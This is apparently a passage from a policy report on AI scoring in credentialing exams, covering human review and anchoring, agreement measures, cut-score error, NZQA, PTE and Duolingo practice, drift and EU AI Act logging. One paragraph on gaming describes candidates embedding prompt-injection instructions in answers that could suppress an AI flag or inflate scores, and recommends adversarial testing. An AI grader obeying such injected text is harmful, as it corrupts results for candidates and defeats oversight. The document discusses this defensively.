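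The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. The experiments varied widely. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only limited human checks. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments may explain this.

AI may already mark more consistently than people in some scoring tasks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 171 AI configurations on 570 students' computer vision exams, each marked by two people. The best configuration had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human graders differed by 2.61. Choosing the best of 171 configurations overstates the AI's accuracy, but an examiner who is less accurate than the AI can easily make a score worse by changing it.

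Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that, unless people can correct such mistakes, each case should go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

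Other evidence supports human review. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of an AI's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted these statements, and those who used the AI made fewer errors overall.

Training may explain part of the difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 earlier studies and found that only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. Where participants saw AI explanations but got no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 better, although the true difference could be zero. The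 studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. Feedback is also not always enough. DHInsights reports that doctors kept believing an AI's false classification of patients even after seeing evidence against it.

### How many errors remain after review

A credentialing body can estimate the benefit of review from three numbers: the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that reviewers catch (c), and the share of its correct scores that they change (w).

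error after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The first part counts the AI errors reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors reviewers add. These correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). The body first has to define an error, for example as a score more than two marks from an expert panel's agreed score.

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 scores, of which 4% are wrong, and reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct ones.

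| Errors caught | AI errors missed | Correct scores wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | 0 | 400 (4.0%) |
| 30% | 280 | 96 | 376 (about 3.8%) |
| 90% | 40 | 96 | 136 (about 1.4%) |

If reviewers catch 30% of the 400 errors, 10,000 reviews reduce the total number of errors by only 24. If they catch fewer than 96, or 24%, review adds more errors than it removes.

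Human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If only 100 of 10,000 AI scores were wrong, reviewers who corrected 30 of them but wrongly changed 1% of the 9,900 correct scores would raise the number of errors from 100 to 169. To reduce errors, they would have to catch far more of the wrong scores or change fewer of the correct ones.

A catch rate as low as 30% is plausible. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations on average. In one version of the task, they also rejected about 16% of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was only 66%, when guessing would have given 50%, so trained examiners with clear criteria should do better. A credentialing body can learn its own examiners' catch rate only by testing them.

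### What an override rate can show

A low override rate can mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewer is passive. The example below shows how much these cases can differ when two programmes each review 1,000 proposed scores.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong scores that examiners correct | 18 | 18 |
| Correct scores that examiners wrongly change | 2 | 2 |
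| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left | 4 | 84 |

The programmes' override records look identical, but Programme B leaves 21 times as many errors. If 200 accepted scores from each programme were marked independently, the markers would find on average fewer than one error in Programme A and about 17 in Programme B.

A high rate is ambiguous too, because the person who changes a score may be the one who is wrong. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) attributes 7.5% of the grading mistakes in its study to people, after a further review found that the AI had been right. The direction of changes is another clue. If examiners often lower proposed scores but almost never raise them, they may be letting harsh scores stand, as the Greek teachers did. An AI that is too lenient would produce the same pattern, so telling the two apart also requires independent marking.

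### Review designs that preserve judgement

The time needed for careful review depends on the design. If an examiner needs six minutes to mark an essay from scratch and four to check a proposed score, 1,000 essays would take 100 hours to mark or about 67 hours to review.

| Design | Added cost for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|
| Examiners mark before they see the AI score | At least 33 hours, which cancels the saving |
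| 50 planted errors | About 3 hours, plus preparation |
| A reason for every decision, at 20 seconds each | About 6 hours |
| Independent marking of a 10% sample | 10 hours |
| Limits on workload | More examiners or later results |
| Rotating reviewers | Training for more examiners |

Planted errors, written reasons and an independent sample would bring the total to about 86 hours, so the AI would save only 14. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, likewise warns that human review is hard to add without losing AI's efficiency.

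Having examiners mark before they see the AI's score is the most direct protection against anchoring, but it works only if the system keeps the first mark. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave an answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The system should therefore lock the examiner's first mark and send large differences to a second examiner. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) provides some evidence for keeping an independent human mark. It found that one human and two AI raters gave more reliable scores than three AI raters.

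Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Staff can use old essays with agreed marks, so that no current candidate is at risk, and attach proposals that are several marks too high or too low. If examiners catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, although the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. Duolingo's experiment with fake flags used the same idea. Showing examiners which errors they missed also gives them feedback that was missing from most of the studies Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

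Examiners need preparation before they start. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, examiners must first show that they can mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. A credentialing body could add some wrong AI proposals to such a sample. A plain warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who knew that the AI could be wrong reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, though people who notice an error may not correct it.

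Workload limits should depend on how hard the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as checking gets harder. A limit of 15 essays an hour gives an examiner four minutes for each, but long clinical reports would need a lower hourly limit.

If examiners must give a reason only when they override the AI's recommendation, accepting it is easier. They should give a reason whether they accept or override it, ideally by citing the part of the response that supports the score. Goulas and colleagues provide indirect support, since they found that teachers who saw the AI as responsible for its mark were more likely to let a harsh mark stand. Written reasons can turn into stock phrases, so someone should check for repeated wording.

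Rotation has less direct evidence behind it. A newcomer may notice mistakes that an examiner no longer sees after weeks with the same AI, but newcomers know less about that AI's usual faults.

A credentialing body can avoid most of these problems by having a person mark first and the AI check that marking, as an automated second reader does. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes this kind of checking as promising. However, it saves much less marking time than having the AI recommend a mark first.

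### Safeguard or a way to shift blame

The case for human review is that examiners can notice things the AI was not prepared for, such as a correct method missing from the marking criteria. The cardiology trial suggests that experts can catch serious errors when they know the subject and have time to check. A candidate who fails can also ask a person to explain and reconsider the score.

Critics doubt that review usually works like this. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green's argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them, so the policies "legitimize" faulty algorithms. Green would shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Other critics call the reviewer a "moral crumple zone" because she takes the blame when a system she barely controls fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Zhu uses "human liability sponge" for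 much the same role, and warns that organisations often have human review without checking whether it works.

Much of this dispute depends on what share of errors reviewers catch, which organisations can measure. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, similarly complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. Without such a test, a body has little answer to the critics. Finding that its reviewers catch 90% of serious errors would give it good grounds for calling review a safeguard.

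Measurement does not determine who is to blame when an error gets through. If managers give an examiner nine seconds per essay, they are more responsible than she is for the errors she misses. The policy should name as responsible the person who sets workloads and approves the AI, as well as the examiner who accepts each score. Green's institutional oversight would also help, because it would require the credentialing body to show that the whole process works before using it on candidates.

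### Oversight by stakes and for adverse outcomes

Williamson argues that the evidence required should increase with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the result. The suggestions below apply this principle to scores that an AI proposes.

| Stakes | Oversight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a practice essay | A tutor accepts or changes each score, and learners can ask for another look | A short comparison with the tutor's own marks |
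| Medium, such as a software micro-credential | A trained examiner reads each response, works within an hourly limit and gives a reason for every decision | Planted errors before launch, and independent marking of a sample |
| High, such as a nursing licence | An examiner marks before seeing the AI score, and a second examiner settles large differences | Separate catch rates for harsh and lenient errors in each exam cycle, a larger independent sample, and error rates for different groups |

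Evidence of the AI's accuracy should come from the credentialing body's own exam. The University of Cambridge's *OpRaise Report* found that AI accuracy varied substantially between institutions and advised each to test the system on its own assessments.

Adverse outcomes need an extra check, partly because the Greek teachers were more likely to leave a harsh mark in place when they thought an AI had given it. Before a proposed fail counts in a medium- or high-stakes exam, a second examiner should mark the response without seeing the AI's score or the first examiner's decision. As with the automated second reader, the body should mix in some passes so that the examiner can't tell what the AI recommended. If 150 of 1,000 candidates have proposed fails and the body adds 50 passes, the second marking takes 20 hours at six minutes per response. The added passes also let the body check for false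 passes on a small scale. Scores near the cut score need closer review whichever side they fall on.

When AI recommends refusing a renewal because evidence is missing, that evidence may exist outside the file. A staff member should tell Dana what appears to be missing and give her time to supply it before anyone decides.

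## AI that decides a score or an outcome

When AI scores count without an examiner's approval, the credentialing body has to find errors by testing the system and by checking selected results.

### Three ways AI can decide

AI may set only part of a score. Suppose Dana's exam has multiple-choice questions worth 70% of the marks and an essay worth 30%, and AI scores the essay. If it scores her essay 5 points too low on a 100-point scale, her total falls by 1.5 points. That error makes her fail only if she would otherwise have passed by less than 1.5 points.

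AI may set a candidate's whole score, which software then compares with a fixed cut score. If the AI scores her 5 points too low, her total drops by the full 5 points. But people chose the cut score, and the credentialing body can see how close each candidate came to it.

AI may instead judge competence directly. A system could analyse a video of Dana scanning a patient and report only "competent" or "not competent". Such systems often calculate a probability and then apply a threshold, for example by passing everyone above 50%. The threshold works as a cut score, but a software developer may have chosen it. The body should have experts set the threshold and insist on seeing the probability, because otherwise it can't tell a borderline candidate from a clear one. Even then, NCCA and the draft of ISO/IEC 17024 do not allow AI to be the final authority on certification.

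### How developers train and release a scoring model

A scoring model usually goes through five steps:

1. Experts score a large sample of real answers.
2. Developers train the model to predict the experts' scores.
3. They test it on scored answers that they kept out of the training.
4. Named people approve a fixed version for live use.
5. The body compares live scores with new human scores, and developers retrain the model when necessary.

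A general-purpose language model can skip the second step, because staff can give it the marking criteria and a few scored examples instead, but it still needs the other four steps.

The first step sets the standard that the model will copy. PTE Academic is an English test that universities and governments use for admissions and visas. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* describes a field test of more than 10,000 people with 126 first languages among them. This variety matters because a model trained on a few accents may score others wrongly. The model also copies the experts' faults, so if they gave long essays too much credit, it probably will too.

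Rare scores are hard for a scoring model to learn. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs national school exams, uses AI to score a writing test in which most essays get middling marks. Dong and Darr (2026) report in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* that NZQA retrained its model on 80% of the human-marked essays at the extremes of the score range, but only 30% of those in the middle. Dong and Darr advised NZQA to also sample each question separately, because it had pooled answers to different questions.

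Four approvers test each new version of NZQA's model by hand before its release, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). A person also checks each set of results before NZQA sends it out. Small technical choices need approval too, including how to round the model's two-decimal scores to the whole numbers that examiners give. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) warns that two common programming languages round 2.5 down to 2 by default, although exam scores conventionally round up to 3.

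### Why high agreement can hide wrong results

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the AI and an examiner give the same score, and adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point. Both can be misleadingly high when most answers get the same score. In one part of New Zealand's May 2026 test, examiners gave 77% of essays a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A program that gave every essay a 3 would have matched the examiners exactly on 77% and been within one point on 95%.

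Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for this by comparing the differences between the AI's and the examiners' scores with those expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (total of squared differences) / (total expected if the scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that always gives a 3 would get 0. Squaring makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point difference.

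Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does not show which disagreements change a result. Suppose examiners score 100 essays from 1 to 4, with 25 essays at each score and a pass mark of 3. Two AI systems each differ from the examiners by one point on ten essays. Each system's squared differences total 10, compared with 250 if the scores were paired at random, so both have a QWK of about 0.96, whether or not their disagreements cross the pass mark.

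| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | Five 1s become 2s, and five 2s become 1s | Five 2s become 3s, and five 3s become 2s |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| QWK | 1 − 10/250 = 0.96 | 1 − 10/250 = 0.96 |
| Wrong results, if the examiners are right | 0 | 10 |

The agreement figures are identical, but System B produces five false passes and five false fails.

Dong and Darr's seven measures of agreement for New Zealand also don't include the share of students whose pass or fail result would have changed. Each essay gets four scores from 0 to 4, for a total out of 16. In May 2026, the QWK for these totals was 0.872, but the AI matched the examiner's total exactly on only 40.1% of essays and was within one point on 84.5%.

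The usual comparison with agreement between human examiners can also mislead. Dong and colleagues put the typical QWK between two human examiners at about 0.6 for each part of the mark, compared with 0.717 for NZQA's model on a 2025 exam. A model learns from many examiners and averages out their quirks, so it can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other, but it can still be wrong about a particular essay.

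Two other measures deal with results directly. Decision accuracy is the share of candidates who get the result that matches their true ability. Decision consistency is the share who would get the same result on two equivalent exams. An AI that marks everyone ten points too low could have high decision consistency and still fail many competent candidates.

Under the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a testing body that scores complex answers by computer should document the algorithm's accuracy, the reasons for using it and the features of answers at each score level. For pass/fail decisions, it should estimate how many candidates would get the same result if the process were repeated. It should also monitor scoring quality, correct systematic errors and collect evidence for relevant groups of candidates. The *Standards* set no minimum quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

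### How AI error changes results near the cut score

A candidate's true score is the average she would get over many equivalent exams. Her score on any one day differs from it because of the questions she happens to get, her concentration and other chance factors. Measurement error is the typical size of that difference.

Suppose the cut score is 70 and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A candidate with a true score of 73 fails if measurement error lowers her score by more than 3 points, which happens about 16% of the time. If AI scoring adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points, and she fails about 20% of the time. Her chance of getting the same result on two equivalent exams falls from 73% to 68%.

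The last column below adds a consistent bias, with the AI marking everyone one point too low on average.

| True score | Chance of failing without AI error | With random AI error | With random AI error and a one-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 37% | 39% | 50% |
| 73 | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| 76 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 80 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

For the candidate at 73, a one-point bias does more harm than the 2 points of random error.

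AI can reduce scoring error when it replaces a human examiner who makes larger errors. If random examiner error accounted for 2.5 points of the 3-point total error, replacing the examiner with an AI that has an error of 2 points would lower the total to about 2.6. The candidate at 73 would then fail only 12% of the time. A credentialing body therefore needs to measure its examiners' errors as well as the AI's.

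### Choosing which results to review

Most results that AI error could change are near the cut score. Suppose scores average 75 with a standard deviation of 10. Reviewing everyone within one combined error of the cut score (3.6 points either side) would cover about 25% of candidates, and doubling that distance to 7.2 points would cover about 48%.

Reviewing the narrower band would catch nearly all of the random AI errors that change a result. Among 10,000 candidates, a random AI error of 2 points would change about 550 results. All but about 20 of these would be within 3.6 points of the cut score, so the extra 2,300 reviews in the wider band would correct at most about 20 more. Reviews in either band would correct only the AI's errors, not the 3 points of error in the exam itself.

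The calculation also assumes that the AI makes no unusually large mistakes. If it misreads an essay completely or a candidate tricks it, the score can be far from the cut score. Dong and Darr found that the AI and the examiner differed by two or more points on about 254 of 129,624 part-scores. That is only 0.2%, but a review of only the scores near the cut score could miss some of these cases. Checking a random sample and automatically flagging odd answers help find them.

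For medium- and high-stakes exams, the illustrative control tiers require experts to review every proposed fail and every score near the cut score. In this example, experts would review the 31% of candidates whom the AI would fail and the 14% who pass by less than 3.6 points. Adding a 5% sample of the clear passes brings the total to nearly half of all candidates. This costs more than reviewing only scores near the cut score, but it protects candidates whom the AI wrongly fails by a wide margin.

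### Three systems in use

| | PTE Academic | Duolingo English Test | New Zealand writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI scores | All question types | The test as a whole | All essays submitted digitally |
| What people check | Unusual answers, and content in seven question types | Every session, for rule-breaking | Essays near the cut score, flagged essays and some with extreme scores |
| Who sets the required score | Universities and governments | Universities and other institutions | NZQA |

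Pearson widened its human review of PTE Academic in 2025. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* (2024) required people to review content in two question types. The current guide lists seven, including two new speaking tasks that Pearson (2025) announced for August that year. For these question types, the AI and a person both score the content of each answer, and a second person settles any disagreement.

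The weights in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* show that these seven question types make up about 54% of the overall score. People decide less than that, because AI alone scores pronunciation and fluency in the speaking tasks. The content review still has a large effect, since an answer that gets zero for content gets no marks for anything else. PTE Academic therefore mixes two levels in one answer, with AI deciding some marks and people making the final decision on others.

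A candidate who disputes a PTE score can ask for human examiners to rescore the test. Two score each extended answer separately, and a third settles any differences. The new result replaces the old one even if it is lower. Like any appeal, this can correct only the scores that candidates dispute.

Duolingo says that a "grading engine" calculates the scores on the Duolingo English Test. Proctors review every session, but they look for cheating rather than scoring errors, so their review does not lower the decision impact level of the scoring. Institutions receive a sample of the candidate's writing and speaking with the score, which lets them notice an obvious mismatch.

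New Zealand has the most detailed public evidence. Students must meet a writing standard for their school qualification, and the only results are "Achieved" and "Not Achieved". After trials in 2024, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) began using AI to score the test in May 2025. To check the first live exam, NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who marked 20,128 responses from over 36% of students without seeing the AI's scores. They checked essays near the cut score and any that the AI had scored with low confidence. NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* confirms that the human mark overrides the AI's.

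NZQA used a commercial model in 2025 and first used its own model live in May 2026. Its checks that month covered about 30% of scripts, in three groups:

- about 5,500 with a low-confidence or safety flag
- up to 1,000 to which the AI gave very low or very high scores
- about 10,000 near the cut score

Reported accuracy depends on the measure used. NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told 1News that a trial had found 80% agreement, the same as between human markers (*AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests*, 2025). NZQA later reported exact agreement of 62% for a sample from the 2024 pilot and 64.9% for the first live exam. The 80% may come from a different measure or sample, so a body that publishes an agreement rate should define it.

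Dong and Darr judged the 2026 model fit for continued use. Because agreement was high, they suggested that NZQA could check fewer essays near the cut score, or let examiners see the AI's scores there instead of marking blind. Letting examiners see the scores would be risky, because it would expose them to anchoring in the cases where a small change matters most and would raise measured agreement even if the AI had not improved. NZQA should first publish how many results its blind markers change. Dong and Darr also recommended a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, which would clearly improve on the current sample, since NZQA chose most of those scripts for being difficult or borderline.

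### Group differences

An AI can be accurate on average and still mark one group too low. If it marks only that group down, by an average of one point, a member with a true score of 73 fails 29% of the time, compared with 20% for anyone else with the same true score.

In New Zealand, exact agreement in May 2026 was 80.7% for Māori students and 79.1% for non-Māori students, and 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. Dong and Darr found no substantial differences between groups. But equal agreement rates do not prove equal treatment, because the remaining errors could lower one group's scores and raise another's.

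In every comparison by ethnicity or school background, the gap in average scores was wider in the AI's marks than in the examiners'. It widened most between schools facing fewer and more socioeconomic barriers. On one task, that gap was 0.22 points in the examiners' marks and 0.28 in the AI's. These increases are small, and the same students appear in several comparisons, but an exam body should still monitor the bias because it ran in the same direction every time.

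The review's agreement rates for the socioeconomic groups look wrong. All three are below 74%, although the overall rate is 79.6%, and the group sizes do not match those elsewhere in the review. NZQA should correct these figures before relying on them.

All these comparisons treat the examiners' marks as correct. If examiners undervalue a dialect, an AI that copies them will agree with them and be just as unfair. A credentialing body can check for this by having a diverse panel mark a sample of essays more carefully than usual, without knowing who wrote them.

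### Drift after updates

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how a system scores. It can follow a model update, or a change in the questions or candidates while the model stays the same. In the earlier example, if an update lowered scores by one point, about 360 of 10,000 candidates would fail instead of passing, even though nobody had changed the cut score.

In late 2025, when NZQA used its own model only for quality checks, the model's totals averaged 0.51 points below the examiners'. In May 2026, after retraining, the gap was 0.29 points. Dong and Darr think retraining probably helped, but they cannot separate its effect from differences in questions, students, examiners and the choice of scripts.

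Before releasing a new version of the model, staff can use it to score the same few hundred old answers that earlier versions scored. Because the answers are the same, any change in the scores must come from the model. The set should include many answers near the cut score, and staff should count how many results change. In 2026, ClearPoint found that NZQA had no way to score an exam with a previous version of its model, which makes it harder to investigate a disputed result. NZQA accepted ClearPoint's recommendations, which include adding this capability.

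Drift is harder to control when a credentialing body rents a general-purpose language model, because the vendor may change the model without changing its name. The contract should fix the version for a whole exam cycle. Studies such as Habibullah and colleagues' test on computer vision exams compare AI and human scores on university work at a single point in time, so they can't show how a licence exam's results would change after an update.

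### The case for and against automatic decisions

Faster results are the clearest benefit of AI scoring. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that AI scoring and other process changes returned results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024. Schools could then give students who had failed some help before their next attempt. Someone waiting for a licence could gain a month's wages if results came that much sooner.

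The other main argument is consistency. Pearson's *How do you know PTE Academic's computer marking works* claims that its system marks like an expert but without possible bias, lapses in concentration or variation between examiners. A model does not get tired, and one fixed version can apply the same standard to every candidate. But the claim about bias goes too far, because the system learned from human ratings.

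Gaming is a serious objection because a trick that works on the model will work for everyone who learns it, whereas human examiners may not all fall for the same trick. Candidates can memorise impressive passages that fit almost any question, or copy the question and marking criteria into their answers. They can also try prompt injection, which means writing instructions to the AI in their answers. Dong and Darr advise caution about prompt injection because NZQA uses a language model to flag suspicious essays, and an injected instruction might suppress the flag. A successful trick could also produce a score so high that a review of scores near the cut score would miss it. A credentialing body should pay people to try such tricks before launch.

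Explanations of results are often weak. Pearson gives no reasons when a human rescore changes a result, partly to keep its questions secure. When students fail, NZQA gives them a report on how they did against each part of the standard, but the AI may not distinguish those parts well. Its scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the examiners' scores. A student with strong ideas but poor organisation could therefore get a correct total but misleading feedback.

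Automatic scoring can also erode the expertise needed to check it. The Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports on a September 2026 paper for New Zealand's secondary teachers' union. The paper argues that teachers learn what the standards mean by marking, and that AI helped cut the number of check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. The union has an interest in keeping this work, but a loss of marking expertise could also harm the AI, because developers need good human marks to train and test each new version.

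Whether AI or humans should score an exam depends mainly on which makes fewer harmful errors on that exam. If a credentialing body has measured both and the AI does better for every group it can test, human scoring is hard to defend on accuracy alone. Faster results are a poor reason to let AI decide who gets a licence when the body hasn't made that comparison.

### Evidence, monitoring and stop conditions by stakes

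A stop condition is a preset limit at which the body stops the automatic release of AI scores. The suggestions below build on the illustrative control tiers.

| Stakes | Evidence before use | Monitoring | Stop automatic release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a practice test | A trial against a tutor's marks | A small sample and a log of complaints | Several learners report clearly wrong scores |
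| Medium, such as a software micro-credential | Pass/fail errors compared with those of two examiners, and a test on the body's own exam | Expert review of fails, scores near the cut and some clear passes, plus a fixed set of old answers after each update | The AI changes more results than a second examiner would, or average scores on the fixed set move by half a point |
| High, such as a nursing licence | An independent evaluation, a full exam cycle alongside human scoring, error rates for each group and attempts to trick the system | As for medium, with blind marking of a larger random sample, group comparisons and an outside recheck in each cycle | Any medium-stakes condition applies, the AI is harsher or more lenient towards one group, or a trick succeeds |

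A body needs a large enough sample to apply these limits. Suppose two examiners disagree about pass or fail on 4% of answers, and the AI disagrees with an examiner on 35 of 500 randomly chosen answers, or 7%. The true rate is plausibly between 5% and 10%, so the AI is probably worse than a second examiner and the body should stop. If the sample had only 50 answers and four disagreements, the true rate could be from 3% to 19%, a range too wide to show whether the AI is worse than a second examiner. A specialty that examines 20 people a year may never collect enough evidence, so its examiners should keep making the decisions.

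Stopping AI marking is realistic only if people can take over. At six minutes per essay, 10,000 essays take 1,000 hours. A hundred examiners could finish in two days, but 20 would need 50 hours each, and candidates would wait more than a week. An exam body that lets its examiners go after a successful launch will be under pressure to release doubtful scores, so it should name backup examiners in its plan and pay them to stay in practice.

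## What to record and how to audit it

The safeguards described so far all depend on records. A credentialing body cannot measure review times, notice drift or reopen a disputed result unless it kept the right information at the time.

### Four records

The audit log, from which a later reviewer can reconstruct how a result came about, is only one of the records a body needs.

| Record | Contents | Main purpose | When staff update it |
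|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI uses | Each AI use, its two ratings and the reasons for them | Knowing what AI the body uses and who approved it | When a use starts, changes or ends |
| Evidence file | Validity evidence, error rates, and reviewers' training and authority | Justifying the use | Before launch and after each exam cycle |
| Event log | Each AI output and what people did with it | Explaining one result | Software adds entries automatically |
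| Change record | Versions of the model, prompts, marking guides, cut score and review screen | Finding out which version applied on a given day | Before each change |

The register brings together the notes that a body makes when it classifies a use. An entry for Dana's exam might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI use | Proposing essay scores in the sonography exam |
| Stakes | High; 61% of candidates said an employer required the certificate |
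| Stated level | Recommending |
| Actual level | Recommending; median review time was four minutes in the last exam |
| Reach | 2,000 candidates a year; the essay carries 30% of the marks |
| Control tier | 3 |
| Approval | Name of the approver, date and date of the next review |

Recording the approver's name would have shown who decided to use AI for California's February 2025 bar exam. The register also supplies the details for annual reports to NCCA. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024 requires top management to review the whole management system at least once a year and to consider AI use in that review.

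The evidence file should show that reviewers can intervene. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the events that trigger intervention, and a way to escalate problems. It warns that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight.

### Log fields for each level

Every event record needs a date and time, a case or question number, and the versions of the model and settings. The other fields depend on the decision impact level. For uses that recommend or decide, the record includes the supporting fields that apply.

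| Level | Fields to add |
|---|---|
| Generating | Prompt and source texts, AI draft, human edits, approver |
| Supporting | Flag, evidence behind it, reviewer, finding |
| Recommending | Proposed score or outcome, what the reviewer saw and when, final decision, reasons |
| Deciding | Full input, score components before rounding, cut score version, time of release, any later correction |

The credentialing body should keep rejected drafts of generated questions as well as approved ones. Yaacoub and colleagues propose storing the model version, prompt, date and reviewer's actions with each question. In their trial, instructors reviewed 100 doubtful questions. They approved 38 unchanged, edited 41 and rejected 21. A question bank containing only the 79 approved questions would not show that 62 of the 100 drafts were edited or rejected.

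For supporting uses such as proctoring, the log should keep the flags that reviewers dismiss. Without them, the credentialing body can't calculate the software's false flag rate. The log should also record whether the software ran for each candidate without a flag. Otherwise, a missing flag could mean either that the software found nothing or that it crashed.

For recommending uses, the order of events matters. If the log shows that the examiner saved her own mark at 10:18 and the AI's score appeared at 10:19, that score could not have anchored her first mark. A single entry reading "approved, 10:20" does not show which came first.

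When one AI system passes its output to another, the two may keep separate logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when several AI agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it. If a transcription system and a scoring system use the same case number, for example, staff can join their log entries later.

### An appeal reconstructed from the log

Suppose Dana scores 69.2 on her exam, where the cut score is 70, and appeals. Her multiple-choice answers earned 50.6 of the 70 marks available. AI proposed 62 out of 100 for her essay, which carries the other 30 marks. The log and the change record contain these entries:

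| Date and time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Change record | Marking guide 4 approved for exams from 1 March; it accepts a second method of measuring image depth |
| 3 March, 11:52 | Log | Essay received for case 4471; hash stored |
| 4 March, 02:10 | Log | Model 2.3 proposes 62, using marking guide 3; four marks lost because "method not in guide" |
| 5 March, 10:14 | Log | Examiner 17 opens the essay and the proposed score together |
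| 5 March, 10:19 | Log | Examiner 17 accepts 62 and gives the same reason |
| 5 March, 15:40 | Log | Examiner 22 marks the essay without seeing either score and gives 61, using marking guide 3 |
| 6 March, 09:00 | Log | Total of 69.2 compared with cut score version B (70); fail |
| 9 March | Change record | Scoring platform and examiners' screens switched to marking guide 4 |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the essay would change the code. The appeals reviewer, who took no part in the original decision, can now work through the case:

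1. The stored essay still matches its hash, so this is the text that Dana submitted.
2. The arithmetic is right, because 50.6 + 0.30 × 62 = 69.2.
3. Two examiners had time to read the essay and reached similar marks.
4. All the marks came from guide 3, although guide 4 applied from 1 March.
5. A new examiner marks the essay with guide 4 and gives 66. Dana's total becomes 50.6 + 0.30 × 66 = 70.4, so she passes.

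The body adds the correction as a new entry and leaves the old ones in place. It can then search the log for other essays marked with guide 3 after 1 March. Suppose it finds 412 essays. The disputed criterion was worth 10 essay marks, so the old guide could have lowered a candidate's total score by at most 3 points. Only 35 of the candidates who wrote these essays failed by 3 points or less, and re-marking their essays at six minutes each takes three and a half hours.

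If the log omitted the version of the marking guide, the essay, the arithmetic and the review times would all still look right, and two examiners would still agree with the AI. The reviewer would probably uphold the fail. Even if a new examiner used guide 4 and gave 66, the four-mark difference would look like ordinary disagreement between examiners. Dana would get her certificate, but nobody would know to check the other 35 essays. Without a good log, re-marking can correct one result but may not reveal why it was wrong or who else the error affected.

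Other gaps in the record would keep reviewers from deciding other appeals. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that checks for gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, including missing fields, broken links between inputs and outputs, and logs with no system version. If the link between Dana's essay and her score broke, the reviewer could not be sure that the 62 was hers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

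If an exam use is high-risk under the Act, the logging duties start with the other high-risk duties on 2 December 2027.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

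The Act does not list the fields that an exam scorer must log. Article 12 sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, and that list includes the people who verified a result. The article also requires an appropriate level of "traceability", but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act never defines the term. A vendor could therefore meet the requirement with a log that does not identify Dana's marking guide.

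Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duty.

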